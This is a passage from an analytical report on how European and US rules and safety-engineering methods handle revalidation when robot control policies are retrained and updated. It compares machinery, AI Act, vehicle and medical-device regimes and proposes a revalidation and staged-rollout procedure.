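Suppose the packing robot's maker retrains its policy every month and installs each new version on robots already at work, without changing the arms, grippers, sensors or safety hardware. None of the laws and standards below sets a number of trials the new version must pass. Under the European machinery rules that take effect in January 2027, the maker can usually decide alone that such an update needs no new approval, if it planned for updates when it sold the robot. European car rules and American medical-device rules give an outside authority more control.

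| Regime | What reopens approval | Who decides | What needs retesting | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | An unplanned change that adds danger and makes certain new protection necessary | Usually whoever makes the change; an outside body for some learned safety functions | Whatever the new assessment covers | The manufacturer, or whoever made the substantial modification |
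| EU AI Act (no longer applies directly to most machinery questions) | A change outside the original assessment that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The provider, sometimes with an outside body | The requirements for high-risk AI | The provider |
| ISO 10218:2025 | A change that undermines the application's risk assessment | The integrator or user | The protective measures that the change affects | Depends on contracts and local law |
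| EU and UN vehicle rules | A change to something the type approval covers | The maker first, then the approval authority | The affected requirements | The vehicle manufacturer |
| US vehicle law | Nothing before release; a safety defect leads to a recall | The maker, or the regulator if the maker doesn't act | No fixed tests | The vehicle manufacturer |
| US medical-device change plans | A significant change outside the authorised plan | The regulator approves the plan, and the maker applies it | The tests in the plan | The device manufacturer |

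### Planned updates under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The directive gave little guidance on which changes amounted to a "substantial modification" and so needed a new assessment, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The new definition has four conditions, and a change has to meet all of them:

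1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The added danger makes it necessary to add guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or to take extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

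A monthly update that the maker planned from the start doesn't meet the second condition, so it isn't a substantial modification, even if version 13 turns out to be more dangerous than version 12.

In return, the maker has to consider updates before selling the robot. The recitals (introductory explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* call for a risk assessment that covers the software updates foreseen at the time of sale. But the definition doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A risk assessor can work with a plan that lists the permitted tasks, loads and speeds, but not with a plan simply to improve the policy every month.

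The fourth condition excludes many unplanned changes too. Suppose a customer retrains the policy without the maker's involvement, and the robot starts handing people knives blade-first. This is a new hazard, but if the remedy is more training, the change probably isn't a substantial modification on a literal reading, because it doesn't require a new guard or protective device. If the retrained robot swings its arms further and the station needs a light curtain wired into the safety controller, the change qualifies. The recitals use a looser test, "new significant protective measures", which could include a software rule. Until a court or an official guide settles which test applies, a cautious customer would follow the looser one.

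Anyone who makes a substantial modification in the course of their work takes on the manufacturer's duties. They must carry out a new conformity assessment to show that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements, and declare the result on their own responsibility. They don't have to repeat tests on other machines in the same assembly that the change doesn't affect, such as a conveyor beside the packing robot. This exemption doesn't settle which parts of the robot's own safety case remain valid.

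The maker still has duties when an update isn't a substantial modification. If the maker has reason to believe that a robot it sold doesn't comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the robot. It must also tell the national authorities if the robot presents a risk.

The rule is stricter for robots sold after the update, because each robot must comply when the maker sells it. A packing robot sold in February with version 13 installed therefore needs an assessment that covers version 13, but a robot sold the previous year can receive the same version without a new assessment. A maker that is still selling a model has to keep its technical file up to date, while one that has stopped selling the model but still updates it has less reason to do so.

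### When an outside body has to approve a safety function

Manufacturers assess the conformity of most machines themselves. For a short list of categories, the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. Two of these categories cover machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function, in a separately sold component or in a system built into a machine.

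A safety function is a function that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. If the packing policy only moves items, and separate hardware limits the arm's speed and force, the policy probably has no safety function. A learned network that detects hands and slows the arm has one. For a built-in system, the notified body's role covers only that system, so a maker that keeps safety functions out of the policy can retrain it without involving the notified body each time.

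The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term covers the monthly policy. The policy's weights stay fixed between releases, so on a narrow reading it doesn't evolve by itself. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* reads the term more broadly, so that a model with fixed weights can qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek (2025) acknowledges that the vast majority of AI systems in use don't change their parameters during operation. On its reading, many learned person detectors would need a notified body even if they never learned anything after leaving the factory. Intertek sells certification services, so it benefits from the broader reading, but the regulation's wording does allow it.

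The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that an expert group endorsed four chapters on November 5, 2026, including one on protecting software from corruption. The drafts on AI safety functions still lacked full agreement in October, and a different subgroup is handling substantial modification. The rules apply in less than seven weeks, and makers still have no official guidance on either topic. The guide will not be legally binding, as the Commission confirmed in its draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

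Once a notified body is involved, the maker's choice of procedure strongly affects monthly updates. Under type examination, the body examines a representative robot and issues a certificate for up to five years. The maker has to report every modification that may affect compliance, and each one needs an addition to the certificate, so twelve such updates a year would require twelve additions.

Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and audits the maker's system for designing, building and testing its machines. The maker reports planned changes to that system, so a routine release doesn't automatically need its own certificate. This suits frequent retraining much better, but it assumes, as Waymo's safety case does, that a sound process will produce safe releases.

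Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire. According to the minutes, however, a machine with an old certificate must still meet any new requirements on AI and cybersecurity that apply to it. If this requires an outside assessment, a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements.

### Knowing which version was running

The Machinery Regulation also has record-keeping rules, which may help more with updates than the definition of substantial modification does. A machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and keep that information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. That should include changes to image pre-processing, which don't show up in the policy's version number.

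Control systems must keep a log of interventions and of each version of safety software for five years after the upload. Self-evolving systems must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. Both records are only for showing compliance to a national authority that gives reasons for requesting them, so the regulation doesn't give an injured packer or the warehouse a right to see them.

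These requirements may not fully cover policies that run in the cloud. The duty to identify software applies to what is "installed on" the machine, so, read literally, it would not cover a supplier replacing the weights on its own servers. A maker could avoid the problem by having the robot record which policy version produced each reply, as the 96-robot research fleet described earlier does.

### The AI Act's rule on changes determined in advance

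The EU's AI Act has its own definition of substantial modification, which covers a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the definition with the 2026 changes marked.

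If this rule applied to the packing robot, the maker could describe the monthly retraining in its original file, along with the measures that keep each version compliant. It's debatable whether a policy that engineers retrain in a data centre "continues to learn", but the general definition excludes planned changes anyway. The AI Act is stricter than the Machinery Regulation in requiring the plan to be part of the initial assessment, whereas the machinery definition refers only to what the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

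The rule no longer applies directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, moved machinery into the category of products to which only a few of the AI Act's articles apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes this as a shift to sector-specific rules. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation itself, and they must apply by August 2, 2028.

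Those additions have to reflect the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They don't have to reflect Article 43, which contains the exception for changes determined in advance. But the core requirements include technical documentation that describes predetermined changes, and the quality management article requires procedures for managing modifications. The maker might therefore have to document its planned updates without gaining the AI Act's explicit exception for them.

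These requirements will cover only AI that the Act classifies as high-risk, and it is unclear whether the packing policy qualifies. A "safety component" now includes a part intended to prevent or reduce risks, and the recitals exclude AI that serves only automation or performance. But the definition also includes any part whose failure endangers people, and a policy that only automates packing can still cause the arm to hit someone when it fails.

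The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), an EU law on the security of connected products, uses "substantial modification" in another sense. Under the Act, a new feature may count as one if it gives attackers more ways in, for example by adding a new kind of input. A monthly update that only improves the robot's grasp probably wouldn't qualify, but one that lets the robot take instructions from a phone app might, even if the arm moves as before.

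### Standards for the application and for robots that balance

ISO 10218:2025, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpieces, task and surroundings. An arm that is safe to work beside when it moves cardboard can be unsafe when it moves knives, so a certificate for the arm doesn't show that a packing station using it is safe.

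The standard has no special procedure for a retrained policy. The integrator, the firm that turns a robot into a working installation, has to revisit the application's risk assessment. If that assessment was based on the highest speed and worst posture that the safety hardware permits, the monthly update may change very little. If it was based on how version 12 usually moved, the integrator has to measure forces and distances again with version 13. Basing the assessment on hardware limits means running the robot more slowly at the start, but the assessment remains valid through more updates.

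ISO standards are voluntary. In the EU, a maker that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply only if the Commission has published a reference to that standard, and only with the requirements it covers. The Commission's April minutes describe a review of about 670 older machinery standards and planned restrictions on those that don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI. The United States does not generally require approval of industrial robots before sale, but employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Standards there gain force mostly through customers, insurers and safety inspectors.

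Robots that have to balance, and so can fall when they lose power, don't yet have their own standard. ISO 25785-1, now in development, will cover two-legged, four-legged and other balancing robots used in industry. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that work on it had officially begun in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, which would put publication around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, called that schedule fast for a standard.

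In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised a review of five ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots, none yet published. Without them, a maker can still sell a humanoid in the EU by showing directly that it meets the legal requirements, but it has to justify its own tests. The same summary says that the standards depend on how a humanoid is used, so those for a production line may differ from those for serving the public. A software update that teaches a factory humanoid to greet visitors could therefore change which standards apply to it.

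### Road vehicles: checking each update

In the EU, a car maker needs approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission has since amended, sets the rules for fully automated vehicles. For updates, it refers to UN Regulation 156, under which the maker needs a certificate for its update process. In outline, the process works like this:

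1. The maker records the old and new software and identifies which vehicles can take the update.
2. It looks for other systems that depend on the part it has changed.
3. It assesses whether the update affects anything the type approval covers, or the vehicle's safety more generally.
4. If the approval is affected, the maker asks the authority to extend it or grant a new one before releasing the update.
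5. The maker tells the vehicle's user about the update and keeps records of what it installed.

The second step is the kind of change impact analysis that might have exposed Waymo's school-bus fault. Unlike the Machinery Regulation, these rules require the maker to go through the whole process for every update, including planned ones.

A software identification number links software to its approval. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses the same system. Under the Commission's rules, a fully automated vehicle must also record the software version for each logged event, such as a collision or a request to a remote operator. An investigator can then work out whether a fault began with an update.

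If the packing robot came under these rules, the maker would have to run the process every month. The authority would probably have to be involved in many updates, because retraining changes the behaviour it approved. The rules don't list which tests to repeat, but they call for makers and authorities to avoid duplicate tests where possible when a new approval is needed only to distinguish software versions.

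Vehicle law also covers a change of body. Two vehicles belong to different types if they differ in features that significantly influence how the automated driving system performs. A similar rule for robots would put those with two-finger grippers and those with five-fingered hands in separate types, even if both ran the same software version.

The Commission's rules define unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle. This comparison, like Waymo's with human drivers, can't replace a test for regressions.

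American law mostly deals with safety defects after they emerge. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and they don't need approval for an update. When a maker finds a safety defect, it generally has five working days to report it to NHTSA, the regulator that handled Waymo's recalls, and must then fix it for free. NHTSA can also order a recall. A new policy could therefore go out every month without outside review. Defects could take much longer to emerge in a few dozen packing robots inside warehouses than in a fleet of cars on public roads.

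### Medical devices: approving the tests in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for planned changes. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

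The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts. The examples show what each might contain for the packing robot, which isn't a medical device and so doesn't come under this system:

- A description of the planned changes. The maker may retrain the policy each month on new box sizes, with items under 2 kg, at the same station and at the same maximum speed.
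- A modification protocol, which sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and the way the update reaches users. Each version has to complete 1,000 dummy-hand trials without a failure and match the approved version's packing rate within a stated margin.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Training on larger boxes might, for instance, lead the robot to reach further towards the packers.

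The maker can release version 13 under the plan, without waiting for the FDA, as long as that version passes every dummy-hand trial. Adding 5 kg items would fall outside the plan and could need a new submission.

The FDA and the Machinery Regulation both make planned changes easier. The FDA reviews the tests and pass marks before the maker knows whether a new version will meet them, and an approved plan makes it harder to lower a pass mark after a disappointing result. Under the Machinery Regulation, however, a maker that assesses its own robot can write a vague plan, and nobody outside the company has to read it before the update goes out.

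This approach works only for changes that a maker can describe in advance. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. Retraining on new box sizes fits that well, but replacing the base model probably doesn't, because the maker can't say much beforehand about what the new one will do differently. The approach also needs a regulator with the staff and expertise to judge robot policies. Machinery law mostly avoids that need by letting makers assess their own machines.

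### Who is responsible, and what they can know

Four parties may share control of one packing robot. A supplier trains the policy, a robot maker builds the machine, an integrator sets up the station, and a warehouse operates it. One company can fill several of these roles, but when they are separate, knowledge about an update is separate too:

| Party | Position under the Machinery Regulation | What it can know about an update | What it may not know |
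|---|---|---|---|
| Policy supplier | A manufacturer only if it sells something the regulation covers, such as safety software | The training data, the changes to the model and its own test results | The customer's tools, site and safety settings |
| Robot maker | Manufacturer of the robot, or of "partly completed machinery" | How the new version moves this body, if the maker tests it | What changed in a supplier's weights, and how each site uses the robot |
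| Integrator | Usually the manufacturer of the finished installation | The layout, guards and assumptions in the risk assessment | Whether updates arrived after the handover |
| Operator | A user, unless it builds or substantially modifies the machine | Near misses, new items and staff habits | How the new version differs from the old one |

A bare robot arm often counts as partly completed machinery, because it can't do a specific job until someone adds a tool and builds it into a station. The firm that completes the station and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of the finished machine. But the regulation treats a robot as complete if it lacks only the software for a job its maker foresaw. The maker of a humanoid sold for packing could therefore be fully responsible for it from the start, even if its policy is downloaded later.

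The policy's supplier may know the most about what changed but have the fewest legal duties. Software that performs a safety function counts as a safety component when a company sells it separately, so its supplier has a manufacturer's duties. A policy that only moves the arm may not count, even though it determines most of what the robot does. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This requirement is also not among those the Commission has to carry over to machinery, so a robot maker will probably need to secure the information by contract.

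The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A maker can be liable for a defect introduced by an update under its control, and the supplier of a defective component can also be liable. An injured packer may have a claim against a policy supplier that had no duties under the Machinery Regulation. But compensation comes after the injury and doesn't ensure that the integrator knows version 13 has arrived.

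Responsibility can also shift when someone other than the manufacturer changes the robot. An importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer if it modifies a robot in a way that might affect compliance. A warehouse takes on that role only if it makes a substantial modification, which is a much higher threshold. If a distributor and a warehouse each fine-tune the same policy on the same recordings, the distributor could take on a manufacturer's duties while the warehouse doesn't.

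The warehouse operator still has to protect its workers. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a guide from a Dutch industry association, sets out duties for employers and owners as well as manufacturers, and stresses risk assessment and documentation when a machine changes. EU workplace law also requires employers to arrange special inspections after events that could make equipment unsafe, including modification work. It is unclear whether an overnight software update counts as modification work. An employer can't inspect the robot after an update unless someone notices the new version number and knows which movements to check.

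## What would a workable revalidation practice look like?

After an update, somebody has to work out which claims in the safety case still hold, repeat the tests behind the others and decide whether the robot goes back to work. Researchers have published methods for most of these steps, usually for cars or ordinary software. A robot maker could combine them into one procedure today, though it would be costly and would still depend on human judgement at several points.

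### York's transfer assurance

The proposal closest to the problem is "transfer assurance", which Picardi and colleagues at the University of York published in 2023. It extends AMLAS, the six-stage method for building a safety case around a learned component, and tries to keep the work in proportion to the change. It has three stages:

1. Engineers build the component and its safety case. They then go through the case's evidence, context and assumptions, look for changes that would invalidate the argument, and build monitors to detect them.
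2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to retrain, people assess what the change does to the safety case and choose a response.
3. Engineers retrain the model, repeat only the AMLAS activities that the change affects, and rebuild the monitors to match the new case.

Some monitors are simple. If engineers trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, the safety case lists adult voices as part of its context, so the system needs a monitor that detects other voices. If the case assumes that a certain kind of object appears once every ten hours, software can count how often it appears.

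It's harder to monitor whether a model's answers are right, because a working robot has no correct answers to compare them with. Picardi and colleagues suggest checking them against other information. A car that reads a 30 mph sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway has probably misread the sign. The hospital supply robot could use a force sensor in its wrist the same way. If the policy acts as though the robot is holding a carton and the sensor registers no weight, something has gone wrong.

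The maker can respond to a failure without retraining the robot. If the robot bursts saline bags, for example, the maker can ban it from handling saline and narrow the safety case to match. When retraining is necessary, Picardi and colleagues want engineers to choose the retraining method partly by how much of the safety case it preserves.

The team acknowledges gaps in the method. It doesn't expect anyone to automate the assessment of a change, which relies on expertise and judgement. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether heavier cartons affect a claim about trapped fingers, and the method has no way to settle it. It also gives no guidance on when to gather more data, relabel the old data or restrict the robot's use. Most importantly, the team had no strategy for repeating only part of the assurance work when a model learns in increments, which is what a maker that updates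 its policy every month most needs. The monitors are useful now, but repeating only part of the work is still mostly a research aim.

### Recording what each check depends on

Assessing a change is much quicker if someone has already written down what each test result relies on. Luo and colleagues want every retained item to have a record of the inputs it needs, what its commands mean, its physical limits, its software dependencies and the evidence that it last worked. A single date for the whole safety case can't show which assumption no longer holds.

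An entry for the hospital robot might look like this:

- Check: the grip never exceeds 20 newtons.
- Last result: passed, in 200 squeezes of a force gauge.
- Depends on: the motor controller's software, the fingertips, the calibration of the force gauge, and the statistics that convert the policy's output into newtons.
- Stale if: any of these changes.
- Cost of repeating: two robot-hours.

This entry would have caught the earlier problem in which new conversion statistics raised the permitted grip from 20 to 35 newtons.

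Software can mark which parts of a safety case a change affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a tool for automated driving that identifies each piece of evidence by a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. When an input changes, the tool finds the branch of the argument that relies on it and reruns only the outdated checks. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) surveys other methods that help engineers find the affected parts, including one that labels each part "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) also considers how much work it takes to regenerate each piece of evidence, so that computers can repeat the checks that take little work while people review the claims with the most serious consequences.

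These tools can follow only the links that somebody has entered. If Waymo's engineers had kept such a record but left out the link between the new predictions and the feature for priority vehicles, the tool would not have marked the evidence about stopped school buses as stale. With a learned policy, the tool will correctly mark nearly all the behavioural evidence stale after every retraining, so the savings come from reusing hardware tests, bench tests of sensors and evidence for limits that separate controllers enforce.

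### Deciding how much to repeat

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, proposes graded change control. Its triggers for an assessment include fine-tuning, new firmware, sensor recalibration, different tools or loads, network changes, new users, and incidents. A minor change may need only targeted regression tests. A change to the robot's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

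The survey doesn't define the limit of a "minor" change, and there is no accepted measure of whether two policies are similar enough to share evidence. The number of changed weights is a poor guide, since a small change to many weights can matter more than a large change to a few. Comparing the two versions' movements on recorded scenes is better, but the average difference can mislead, because two versions that differ by 2 mm on average may differ by 10 cm when a nurse's hand is in the way.

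Until a better measure exists, a maker can grade a change by what it could affect, without trying to judge its size. A simple scale might be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A part that the policy neither controls nor receives data from | Tests of that part |
| An adapter that the robot uses for one task | All tests of that task, and a test that the adapter stays off otherwise |
| Retrained weights that every task uses | All behavioural tests, on every body |
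| A new base model, body part or kind of use | The hazard analysis first, then every check it affects |

This scale will often require more tests than a change needs. But a maker who wants to run fewer has to give a reason, which a reviewer can then challenge.

The safety case also needs an argument about the update itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template called the "continuous-evolution" pattern. Its top claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. This claim rests on an argument that the maker followed its change-control procedure, a comparison with the previous version, and a set of safety indicators that must stay within limits fixed in advance. An audit trail shows who revalidated and approved the new case.

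Lee and colleagues' pattern is for AI systems in general, and its case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so a claim about a robot should also name the body and the site. The pattern only requires that there is no statistically significant degradation. A non-inferiority test with a stated margin would be stronger.

### One procedure

Put together, these proposals give a procedure with seven steps:

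1. Record what every check depends on, before any update arrives.
2. Classify the change, mark the affected checks stale, and write down the pass marks before anyone sees a result.
3. Rerun a fixed set of regression and hazard tests.
4. Test the policy, monitor and fallback together on each body.
5. Release the new version to a few robots and then to more, with rules for stopping.
6. Watch indicators that each relate to a particular claim.
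7. Restrict the robot or roll back the update if an indicator crosses its limit.

The maker can choose regression tests using a rule from *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), in which an AI system revises the code that other AI agents use to control robots. The system has to test each revision on the failures it targets, related cases, and earlier successes it might affect. The earlier successes matter because, in that work, a higher score on the selected tests did not establish that previously working programs would still work.

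A test also needs to score both safety and task completion. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* reports on a safety shield that removed 98% to 100% of violations on five simulated tasks. It did so by discarding the policy's entire command on most steps, so the robot completed none of the tasks. The survey proposes sorting every trial into one of four outcomes: safe success, safe failure, unsafe success and unsafe failure. If version 8 stocks a shelf but brushes past a nurse at full speed, that is an unsafe success, which an ordinary success rate would count as a success.

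A fixed set of tests makes versions comparable but becomes less useful over time. A set written for version 7 contains no saline, and developers may fit the policy to its scenes. The maker can keep a fixed core for comparison, add a test after every incident and for every new item, and have people outside the training team keep a second, hidden set. If a version does well on the core and badly on the hidden set, the developers have probably fitted the policy to the core tests. Every rejection also reveals something about the hidden set, so its owners have to keep replacing scenes.

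Whole-system tests should include deliberate faults. For the hospital robot, a technician might cover a camera while the robot carries two cartons, then measure how soon the monitor reacts and check whether the fallback starts in time and the robot stays upright. Gao and colleagues would also tie each robot to its own checked calibration of cameras, tools and force sensors, because robots of the same model can differ in camera position or fingertip wear.

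### The hospital robot, with a new policy and then a new hand

The table follows the invented hospital robot through two changes. First, the maker replaces version 7 with version 8 on the same hardware. Six months later, the maker fits a softer, three-fingered hand that is 0.8 kg heavier, without changing version 8's weights.

| Check | Version 8, old hand | Version 8, new hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Revise for saline, wet floors and carrying two cartons | Revise for new pinch points and a new way of holding cartons |
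| Emergency-stop distance | Reuse | Repeat, because the arm is heavier |
| Grip-force limit | Recalculate the conversion to newtons and run a short test | Repeat in full with the new fingertips |
| Collision force | Repeat, because speed and posture may have changed | Repeat, because mass and padding have changed |
| Reading labels in recorded images | Repeat | Reuse, if the cameras haven't moved |
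| Person detection | Reuse the bench test; repeat with two cartons in view | Reuse the bench test; repeat with the new hand in view |
| Alarm threshold | Set again from version 8's runs | Check against runs with the new hand |
| Braking and locking the arms | Repeat with two cartons at arm's length | Repeat, and check that the hand keeps its hold |
| Restocking trials | Repeat for ordinary cartons and saline | Repeat for both |
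| Field hours | Keep as a baseline | Keep as a baseline |

After retraining, the maker reuses most of the hardware evidence and repeats the behavioural tests. After changing the robot's hand, the maker can keep the results of tests of what version 8 recognises in recorded images, but has to repeat almost every test that involves touching, lifting or stopping.

Some knowledge about handling objects can also carry over to a new hand. Luo and colleagues give the example of a recovery strategy of letting go, backing away and grasping again. The strategy may still be sound even though the old force threshold and joint movements no longer work. But if it succeeds only after engineers write new code to adapt it, the test has covered the strategy and the new code together.

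A real maker would probably have to fine-tune the policy for the new hand, which would produce version 9. The label-reading tests would then be out of date too, and the robot would need nearly all the checks in both columns. It's unwise to ship a new base model and a new hand in one release, because a failure would then have two likely causes.

### Releasing in stages

Laboratory tests can't cover every supply room, so the maker installs version 8 on a few robots first. The maker has to decide before the release which problems would stop the rollout, or it will be tempted to explain each one away.

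Suppose ten robots in a fleet of 200 run version 8 for eight hours a night over two weeks, a total of 1,120 hours. The maker counts close passes, in which the robot's hand moves quickly within 30 cm of a person. Version 7 had one every 400 hours, so version 8 should have about 2.8 in this time if it is equally good, and about 11 if its rate is four times as high. If the maker stops at the seventh close pass, and the events are independent, it will halt an equally good version about 2% of the time and the worse one about 93% of the time.

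Counting injuries would not work. Suppose version 8 injured someone every 10,000 hours on average, ten times as often as a version that injures someone every 100,000 hours. The ten robots would still have only an 11% chance of injuring anyone during the trial. A staged release therefore depends on counting near misses, and on the assumption that a version with more near misses will also cause more injuries.

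The first ten robots should include every hardware variant in the fleet, with a separate count for each. Gao and colleagues warn that a better fleet average can hide a regression on one gripper revision. If only one of the ten robots has the older gripper, 112 hours is too short to learn much about it, so the maker should keep robots with that gripper in the trial longer.

One objection to a staged release is that it makes test subjects of the nurses around those ten robots. It exposes fewer people than installing version 8 on all 200 robots at once, but more than leaving version 7 in place. The maker can reduce the risk by running version 8 at a lower speed or in quieter rooms, though the trial then gives less evidence about normal use. At a minimum, version 8 should pass the laboratory tests first, and the hospital should know about the trial and be able to refuse it. A patch for a known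 hazard justifies more exposure than a version that stocks shelves 5% faster.

### Watching the claims

A monitor helps only if somebody has decided what to do when it raises an alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what each one should specify, filled in here for close passes:

- The assumption: the robot slows down whenever a person is near.
- The signal: distance from the laser scanner and speed from the arm, ten times a second.
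- The limit: seven close passes in the trial.
- The response and its deadline: all ten robots return to version 7 before the next shift.
- The person responsible: the maker's safety engineer, with a named deputy at night.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) calls for a root-cause analysis when an indicator crosses its limit. Engineers then either correct the original assumptions and limits or change the safety argument itself. The paper's example is automated trucks that aren't designed for heavy snow, where one indicator is how often a truck fails to recognise such snow. If the rate is too high, engineers may have to add sensors or restrict where the trucks drive, and they change the argument to match.

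They expect some early violations to need only a new limit. That is reasonable for a system with little field history, but it also makes it easy for a maker under commercial pressure to relax a limit instead of fixing the problem. Each relaxed limit should therefore come with the analysis that justified it.

Good results are harder to use than bad ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that evidence from service could strengthen, challenge or invalidate claims in a safety case, but note that researchers still have to develop principled rules for this. Nobody can yet say how many nights without an incident should allow the hospital robot to work faster.

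### Rolling back

Rolling back to version 7 by reloading only the policy may be unsafe, because the conversion statistics, the alarm threshold, the monitor and the safety layer's settings may all have changed with version 8. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend restoring the policy together with compatible versions of these components. Gao and colleagues add a calibration check and a physical acceptance test before the robot returns to work.

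The hospital may also have changed in the meantime. If saline now arrives on every trolley, version 7 will have to deal with bags it never learned to handle, so a rollback may also require a ban on saline. Staff and remote operators need to know which version is back, because they may have adapted to version 8.

Rolling back the software doesn't undo a hardware change. Version 7 is untested with the three-fingered hand, however good its record with the old one. To reverse the change, the maker has to keep some old hands in storage, refit them and recalibrate each robot, which could take weeks across many hospitals. Until then, each robot has to be restricted or switched off. A maker should therefore roll out a hardware change more slowly than a software update. A rollback also can't undo an injury such as a crushed hand, so the limits on speed and force have to be in place before the trial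 starts.

### Evidence that revalidation works

The clearest measurement comes from a study of programs that check permissions, which involved no robots. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that decide whether a user may carry out an action. The models made the programs more efficient, often by saving an earlier permission instead of checking it again. After four rounds, the researchers added a rule that a change elsewhere in the system could cause a permission to lapse. Some programs that had passed every earlier test then allowed actions without permission.

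The team followed 72 series of programs. When the system chose which program to run from old test results, 22 series ended with an unsafe program. When it repeated the tests under the new rule before deployment, none did. Repeating the tests raised the average number of validation checks per series by 23.1%, from 439.0 to 540.5. On tests that played no part in the selection, the number of series ending with an unsafe program fell from 23 to 2. Rechecking therefore helped a great deal, but it could catch only the problems its tests covered.

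The experiment is useful for robots because it isolates a general mistake, treating an old pass as current. It also shows that rollback can be unsafe. When the researchers took the latest program in each series that had passed the old tests and ran it under the new rule, 20 of the 72 were unsafe, so an earlier version needs a fresh check before it goes back into service. The 23.1% figure is of little use, however, for estimating the time and labor needed to recheck a robot. A computer can check a permissions program in a moment, while a restocking trial takes minutes of robot time and needs someone to reset the shelves.

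The closest robot experiment is by a different team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*. In their system, Robo-COP, a language model plans a task and calls on either a learned policy or scripted movements. When the system retrains the policy, it tries the new version during a fixed number of task attempts, with the old version available as a fallback. The new version has to satisfy two conditions:

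$$\text{succ}(W) \ge b - \delta_{\text{task}}, \qquad r_c(s) \ge r_{\text{inc}}(s) - \delta_{\text{skill}}$$

Here $\text{succ}(W)$ is the task success rate during the trial period and $b$ is the old version's recent rate. For each skill $s$ that an earlier update added, $r_c(s)$ and $r_{\text{inc}}(s)$ are the rates at which the new and old versions complete it. The two $\delta$ terms are the permitted losses. A language model also checks whether the skills the update was meant to improve now work. The system discards the new version if the robot hasn't used it often enough to judge.

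Across ten simulated tasks, Robo-COP succeeded in 73.8% of new trials, compared with 65.8% for a system that retrained on a fixed schedule and adopted every version, and 64.8% for one that never retrained. Retraining without checks therefore added one percentage point, compared with nine for Robo-COP. The difference can't be attributed to the checks alone, because Robo-COP also chose when to retrain. On three real tasks, Robo-COP succeeded in 50.0% of trials, compared with 38.3% for a policy that never changed.

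These figures measure task completion, not harm. Robo-COP also tests each candidate during real work, which is acceptable in a laboratory but would skip the protected testing stage in a hospital. Its treatment of stored advice is still worth copying. After every decision to adopt or reject a version, it marks as unverified any stored advice against using the policy, since that advice may describe a version no longer in use. A hospital could do the same with its operators' notes about what the robot tends to drop.

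Checks before release seem more dependable than detection afterwards. In simulated tests, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* reports that an acceptance test rejected all 12 deliberately damaged versions, although its calibration made that result nearly certain. A detector for performance drops after release caught nine of the 12. All three misses came from one training run, so the detector may fail completely on some policies.

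### What it costs, and who can pay

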